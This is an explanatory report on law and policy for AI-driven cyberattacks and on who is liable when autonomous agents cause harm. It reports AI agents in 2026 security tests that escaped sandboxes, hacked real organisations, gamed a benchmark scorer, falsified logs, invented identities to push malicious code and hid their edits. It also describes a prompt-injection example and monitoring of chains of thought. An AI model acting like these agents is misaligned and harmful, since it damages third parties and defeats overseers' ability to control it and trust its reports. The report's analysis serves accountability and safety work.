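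Duties that limit the harm after a break-in are therefore a better fit. If the hospital keeps its appointment system separate from its patient records and has backups that an intruder can't reach, the speed of the attack matters less. NIS2 already requires the organisations it covers to take such precautions. The intelligence alliance's statement also mostly repeated familiar advice, such as fixing software quickly and disconnecting systems that don't need the internet.

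### The information-sharing law that keeps expiring

Companies can share warnings of cyberattacks faster if they don't have to consult lawyers first. A hospital that monitors its network traffic for intruders might worry about wiretapping law, and one that exchanges information with a competitor might worry about antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes these worries for companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address from which an attack came, or "defensive measures". According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act also exempts the shared material from freedom-of-information requests and limits federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity purposes.

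The act is voluntary and sets no security requirements for companies. It protects the hospital from lawsuits over its warning, but patients could still sue over the lost records.

Its other weakness is that Congress keeps letting it expire. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November. It lapsed again briefly after 30 January 2026. Congress then renewed it until the end of September, and a temporary funding law extended it to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's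 *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Opinions differ on how much would be lost if the act lapsed. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, finds that the act's sharing system has achieved far less than Washington's enthusiasm for the act would suggest. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. That is weak evidence about a permanent lapse, since companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore their protection, as it did.

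Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that hacked American telephone networks. Wiley Rein is a law firm that advises companies on cybersecurity law, and some of the cooperation in that response might have happened without the act.

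The June executive order from the White House called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for repair. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the resulting federal programme, Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and passes the confirmed ones to software makers. This could ease the verification bottleneck that Anthropic's partners met.

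Gold Eagle depends on companies sharing information voluntarily. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects them to hesitate if sharing could expose them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or bad publicity. Industry groups told House leaders that the administration considers the programme fundamentally at risk without the 2015 act.

Renewing the act unchanged might not be enough. Its definition of a threat indicator covers a newly discovered software flaw, but it may not cover a log of an agent behaving strangely in a developer's own test unless the log also reveals a flaw or a method of attack. Yet FDD lists model behaviour among the things that Gold Eagle needs companies to share. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the act and address AI used for cybersecurity, so legislators could use it to settle whether the act covers such logs.

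### The November advice on liability

In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force went beyond protecting the act of sharing and advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents. News reports differ on which companies it meant.

Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force wants regulators to refrain from enforcement against companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI. The relief appears to be meant for victims of attacks, because the article quotes a reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". A Reuters report carried by CNA supports this reading. According to an administration spokesperson, task force members met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and weaknesses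 without fear of legal consequences. They discussed reporting standards for AI developers separately.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official as saying that agencies should limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. According to the report, the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

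The evidence is strongest for companies that were attacked, because it includes the task force's own wording. An AI developer could benefit when it is the victim, for example if a thief breaks in and copies its model. It is unsettled whether the advice also covers a developer whose agent attacked someone else. Covering such a developer would be hard to reconcile with the position of Jay Clayton, who heads the task force and insists that developers answer for hacking by their products. In October he also said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

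There is a good case for some relief from punishment. A regulator that judges a hospital by what was adequate two years ago may punish it for failing to stop an attack that hardly anyone could have stopped then. Fear of punishment also discourages victims from reporting attacks, which leaves the next victim unprepared and officials without information they need. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

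That last point also supports the main objection, because if officials can't tell which attacks used AI, a company with poor security can blame AI for any break-in and ask for leniency. Companies pay for security every year but face a penalty only if something goes wrong and a regulator acts. Removing the penalty makes it more tempting to put off the spending.

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, has proposed a liability rule that would keep the incentive to take precautions. Under his plan, described in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), a software maker would be liable for harm only if it had skipped certain basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source component. The same rule could apply to attacked organisations. A hospital could then be penalised if it had ignored a known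 flaw for a year, but not if it had installed updates promptly and kept separate backups.

The list of basic steps is hard to keep current. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* describes "reasonable safeguards" as a fast-moving target. A regulator could revise the list every few months and judge each company by the version in force at the time of the attack.

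Congress gave companies narrower protection in the 2022 reporting law. Regulators may not base an enforcement case solely on a report filed under the law, but they may act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. This encourages reporting without excusing bad security, and it seems a better model than a general pause in enforcement. The November advice also protects companies less than it may appear to, because it can't bind courts, state authorities or private plaintiffs. A hospital that relied on it when reporting an attack could still face a class action from its patients.

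### When a government is behind the attack

International law applies mainly to states. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, which courts widely follow, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attributable acts include those of its own agencies and those of private people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

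AI changes the rules on state responsibility less than one might expect. If the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign worked for a Chinese agency, China was responsible for the operation however much of the work Claude did. Csernatoni and Pawlak think responsibility becomes harder to determine when an AI agent goes beyond its original instructions. But a state already answers for officials who exceed their instructions while acting in an official capacity, and it would be odd if it could escape responsibility by giving the same task to software. Contractors are a harder case, because a state that did not control the operation may not be responsible for what a contractor's AI agent did beyond its instructions.

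Proving who was involved is the greater problem, as Csernatoni and Pawlak acknowledge. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as its working hours and preferred tools. If several groups use similar models to run their attacks, those habits may become less distinctive, and an agent can also produce false signals. A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible, so it breaks the law itself if it targets the wrong one.

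Even when the state behind a cyberattack is known for certain, the attack may not breach international law. International law has no general ban on espionage, so stealing a ministry's files may be lawful between states even though it is a crime in the country where it happened. Disabling a hospital is much easier to condemn. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but that norm is voluntary.

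A state may also have a duty, known as due diligence, to stop others from using its territory to harm foreign countries. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow this. France and Germany, among others, say the duty applies to cyber operations, while the United States and Britain have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule.

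The dispute could become important for AI developers. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a hospital in France. Under the French view, the US government would have to take reasonable steps to stop the intrusion even though it is not an act of the United States, but only once the government knew about it or, on some accounts, should have known. Requiring American laboratories to report such incidents would make the government more likely to know, which would also make the international rule more useful.

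### Europe's rules and agents already inside the network

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak consider this a serious gap, because some of the most dangerous autonomous cyber tools may be developed for those purposes.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agent that a contractor builds only for an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act, but a company that sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies still has duties under the Act for that model. The exclusion reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Removing it would restrain European governments and their suppliers but would have little effect on a hostile foreign agency, which would ignore the Act.

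Where no statute limits military use of AI, a supplier's contract may set the limits. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI received a military contract within hours, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. They conclude that Europe can't rely on American developers' promises, because Washington may press the companies to relax them. The episode supports the worry about dependence, although Anthropic kept to its limits and lost the business.

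They mainly argue that Europe's many rules are the wrong kind, because they were made for human attackers and predictable software and focus on checking a product before sale. An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and which tools it can use after an organisation installs it. For example, a workplace assistant might summarise an email containing hidden instructions to copy confidential files to an outside address. If it obeys, the files leak without an intruder breaking through the organisation's defences, because the assistant already had permission to read them.

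Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want duties that apply while an agent is running. Organisations would have to limit what the agent can access, record what it does, report abnormal behaviour and be able to suspend it.

The criticism is partly overstated. NIS2 already binds organisations that use AI in critical sectors, and its duties continue as long as their systems operate. A hospital that gave an AI assistant unrestricted access to patient records could already be breaching it. The AI Act also provides for incident reports after a model's release, and will require logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. Some of the paper's examples are ordinary security failures. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access credentials through a misconfigured database, and a Microsoft assistant summarised confidential emails because of a coding error.

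The existing duties are too general. NIS2 doesn't specify whether an agent needs its own network identity, separate from the employee's. Without one, if a nurse's AI assistant opens 4,000 records in a minute, the log may show only that the nurse opened them, and investigators would have to work out that the assistant did it. Most workplace assistants also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Detailed guidance under NIS2 could fix much of this sooner than a new law, although small organisations would still not be covered.

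More basically, only law-abiding organisations will follow rules for running agents safely. The rules would help the hospital stop an outsider from hijacking its assistant, but the gang would not keep a log of its agent's actions for a regulator. Csernatoni and Pawlak's other proposal is more relevant to the gang. They suggest controls on the services that attackers need, such as access to models, cloud computing, hosting and payments, with clear legal authority to cut off hostile users. In one case they cite, a Russian state group's malware sent queries to an open-source model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked the account if it had known. A gang that ran the model on its own hardware would avoid that control, but it would probably still have to rent servers to attack from.

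## What autonomous agents have done without authorisation

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened in security tests. Developers and official testers told AI agents to break into practice targets, and some of the agents went on to attack real companies and people.

An agent's unauthorised action has four possible explanations, and several can be true of the same case. The agent may have misunderstood what it was dealing with. People may have misconfigured the test, for example by leaving an internet connection open. The agent may have pursued its assigned goal beyond what anyone permitted, or it may have deliberately concealed what it did. To tell these apart, investigators rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because models don't always write down everything that influences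 their choices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many of the tasks may be impossible, since the benchmark's creators estimate that an attacker can't exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the specified flaw.

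From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending them to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

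The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect its customers' data.

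METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to derive the secret strings, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for a way to fool it. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an answer was obtained. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online. Both accounts describe cheating, but METR's better explains why agents that had the right answer days earlier kept going.

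The chains of thought published in August show that many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. This contradicts the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in late July that the models had not known they were hacking. The chains of thought do support the view of a Hugging Face employee, quoted in the same article, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

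This case is therefore best described as agents pursuing a goal beyond what they were permitted to do. The impossible tasks and the agents' mistake about the scorer help explain why the agents kept trying, but not why they crossed a limit they had identified.

Some agents also deliberately concealed their actions. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about tricking the scorer, not people. However, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, which could have misled a human reviewer.

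METR's investigation had important limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company decided which dates and questions the investigation covered and could redact confidential material, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The OpenAI investigation covered neither question.

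### Three organisations, then a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Each model had to find a secret string on a fictional company's network. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

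In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

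In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It attributed nearly everything to misconfiguration and error, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. In September Anthropic revised this view, finding that the models had shown biased reasoning by interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had recklessly pursued a narrow task.

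The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original run and changed the information it received. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. This weakens a hopeful point in the July account, which noted that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself.

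Misconfiguration explains how all these models reached real computers, but not what each did there. Error explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and it attacked much less often in reruns that contained signs the attack was unauthorised. It was still reckless not to check. Mythos 5 more clearly pursued its goal beyond what it was permitted to do, while the research model's behaviour combined error with biased reasoning.

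Anthropic, assessing its own models, found no attempt at concealment in these incidents. It has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. Mythos 5's own statements may not be reliable, because when researchers questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

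### Britain's test on the live internet

AISI had its own incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers so it could measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

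In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get people to run malicious code by sending them messages and files, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

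The agents had internet access by design, so misconfiguration explains less here than at Anthropic. Some runs contained a faulty prompt that led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. That was a serious omission, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part in a test and so had not authorised the action.

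The edited activity is the clearest evidence of deliberate concealment in any of these incidents, because the agent was hiding its purpose from people and not just from a scorer. It is uncertain whether the agent understood that these people were real. The evidence in AISI's analysis is mixed on when the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario.

In a later test, AISI put a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with no real targets, again without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the exercise's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The result supports labelling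 this behaviour as pursuing a goal beyond permission, but the percentages apply only to that simulation.

### How the public found out

The table shows how long each incident took to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly 10–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
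| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | September | Anthropic |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 4 August | AISI |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It told law enforcement and the public anyway, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face went public before anyone had named OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that the breach was a stunt to show off a powerful product, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were.

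OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related system failure on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observation was, and the tests restarted two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had tools for monitoring chains of thought but was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

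Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins, so they might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not searched. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the company did not find the fourth incident until August.

Governments can also learn of incidents late. An AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government received the report only in September.

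### What the tests imply for ordinary use

These tests were unlike everyday uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot to plan a holiday. The testers told the agents to attack something, often set very hard or impossible tasks, and ran the models without the safeguards that customers get.

Developers' measurements suggest that safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

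This is good evidence about public products with their safeguards on, but some people use powerful models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without cyber safeguards. Developers run unreleased models internally, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

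Newer models have improved but are still not reliable. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may overstate how often they would take such actions against a real company.

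Agents have also caused harm during ordinary use. The coding agent that deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes was doing everyday work and needed no hacking skills.

### Why incident counts give no rate

Reported rates of misbehaviour by AI agents depend on what each organisation chose to count and what its agents were doing, so none of the figures here is a general rate. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Its wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity, and raised the total to seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. AISI's figure was 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12.

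AISI's runs weren't fully independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused what it had left behind. Counting the actions as 19 separate failures would overstate how often a new agent would start something similar.

Public databases have even less of the data needed to calculate how often incidents occur. A database of agent incidents in Vienna lists 30 cases, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed worldwide over the same period. If they completed a million, the rate would be about one incident per 33,000 tasks, and if they completed a billion, about one per 33 million.

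The number of cases is uncertain too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that lists Anthropic's breaches under at least two entries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is based on the July disclosure, while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the same three organisations and the company's response. Counting entries would therefore count the same incident more than once. A database also can't include break-ins that nobody has noticed. A rising count may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using more of them, or that companies have started looking for break-ins.

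Incident databases show what can go wrong, but to estimate how likely it is, researchers have to run many agents in the same situation and record both failures and successes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference* with 23 models in 11 test environments. They varied 12 features of the environments to measure how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. Their method allows a proper comparison between models and conditions, although the results may not hold in situations they did not test.

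### The pauses that followed

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July and locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report on the incident.

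Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed them after adding a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and asked outside testers to state clearly which targets are off limits. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. In the spring, before the July discoveries, it had already begun a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments and the transfer of about 150 engineers to security and related work.

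There was good reason to pause training as well as testing, because both companies suspect that training had taught the models to cheat. This is known as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents.

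Despite the August measures, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which it would judge for itself.

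## Who is answerable for an autonomous agent's actions

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no court can punish it or order it to pay damages. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim has to find a person or company behind it whose own conduct was unlawful. The difficulty of doing so depends more on what people had asked the agent to do than on what it did.

### The same break-in in three cases

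Suppose an agent uses a leaked password to get into a wholesaler's server, where it copies the price list and damages some files. The wholesaler spends $60,000 on repairs. A criminal may have told the agent to break in. Or a shopkeeper may have asked a commercial agent to find the wholesaler's best prices, expecting it to read the public website. Or a developer may have been testing the agent's hacking skill on a practice network, and the agent escaped from the network and found the wholesaler without any user involved.

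| | Criminal's attack | Shopkeeper's price search | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended the break-in? | The criminal | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| What had people authorised? | The criminal ordered the break-in; the wholesaler permitted nothing | The shopkeeper authorised a search of public prices | The developer authorised an attack on the practice network |
| Who may have been negligent? | The developer, if its safeguards were poor | The shopkeeper, for supervising badly; the developer, for selling an unsafe agent | The developer, and any contractor that set up the network |
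| Whom can the wholesaler sue? | The criminal, if anyone can find him | The shopkeeper or the developer, if it can prove fault | The developer or the contractor, if it can prove fault |

The wholesaler authorised nothing in any of these cases, and a user can't give permission on the owner's behalf. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised its access, although customers had. An appeals court soon paused the order.

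### Why computer-crime law needs a person

Computer-crime law handles the criminal's attack well. He intended the break-in and knew that he had no permission, and the agent was his tool.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires this intention, which the shopkeeper didn't have. Under Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The shopkeeper didn't know that his agent had found a password.

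The Act fits even less well when an agent misuses access it legitimately has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database. An AI office assistant that reads confidential files for no good reason, with a login that gives it access to them, would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

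The developer's test is the hardest case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. But prosecutors lack a human who decided to break in, and the substitution adds one. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not use the Act, as it stands, to bring charges over these hacks.

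Other lawyers see ways around the problem. Elimu Kajunju of Rimon Law argues that only the first developer whose agent broke out could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents any further one would be at least "knowing". This goes too far. A haulage company with a hundred drivers knows that one of them will probably cause an accident this year, but it does not knowingly cause that accident.

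Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* points to a provision on recklessness, which might apply to a company that disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open. However, that provision covers someone who recklessly causes damage only if they intentionally entered the computer without authorisation.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, has made a bolder claim in court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's evidence includes the company's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set tasks that agents could not solve as intended. Wilful blindness generally requires that someone thought a fact highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring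 tools on the tests might meet that standard, but it might equally have been carelessness.

### Negligence

An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were, by analogy, acting in the course of their work, because they were pursuing the benchmark score that OpenAI had set as their goal. But the rule applies only if the employee breached a legal duty. An AI agent has no legal duties, so the victim must show that people at the company were careless.

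Negligence requires no intent, and the burden of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is negligent to omit a precaution if

**B < P × L**

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring a month of tests costs $20,000 and reliably prevents an escape that would cost outsiders $5 million. If the chance of an escape seems to be 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the developer can skip the monitoring without being negligent. If earlier escapes show the chance is nearer 1 in 50, the expected loss is $100,000 and skipping it is negligent.

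Each public incident makes the next one harder to defend. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not. Weil, writing in July, doubted that OpenAI had been careless, given what it knew and the value of testing a less restricted model. The case against the company has since grown stronger because it has disclosed the warning signs it missed.

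OpenAI has objected that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement but a weak defence against negligence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, and held tug owners liable for having no working radios even though the industry did not generally carry them.

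Recovery also depends on the kind of loss, because American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak. The wholesaler could argue that its damaged files were property, though courts disagree on this point. If the agent had only copied the price list, the wholesaler might recover nothing.

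A California law signed in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. This helps the wholesaler only a little, because the wholesaler must still prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. LASST owned none of the computers, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows plaintiffs to sue a business for violating another law, such as the state's computer access statute. To sue, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it diverted work and resources to deal with the incident, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a medical association could sue on a similar basis. LASST can seek an injunction under the law, but not damages.

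### Contracts

In the shopkeeper's case, a contract may decide which of the two possible defendants ends up paying. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the shopkeeper had to compensate the wholesaler, terms like these could prevent him from recovering the money from the developer, even though he had no way to inspect how the developer had trained the agent. The wholesaler never agreed to the terms, so they don't limit its claim against the developer.

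Contract terms matter most when an agent harms its own user. ITWeb reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. Consumers may be able to challenge an unfair term that makes them bear such losses, but a business is usually bound by the terms it signed.

A company that uses an agent to deal with the public can't expect to avoid responsibility for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

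### Europe's product liability rules

Under product liability law, a claimant must show that a product was defective and caused damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that breaks into a server when its user asked for a price search seems to meet that definition.

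The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Developers can't exclude this liability by contract. They have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. The incidents of 2026 will make it hard to argue for agents that exceed their instructions.

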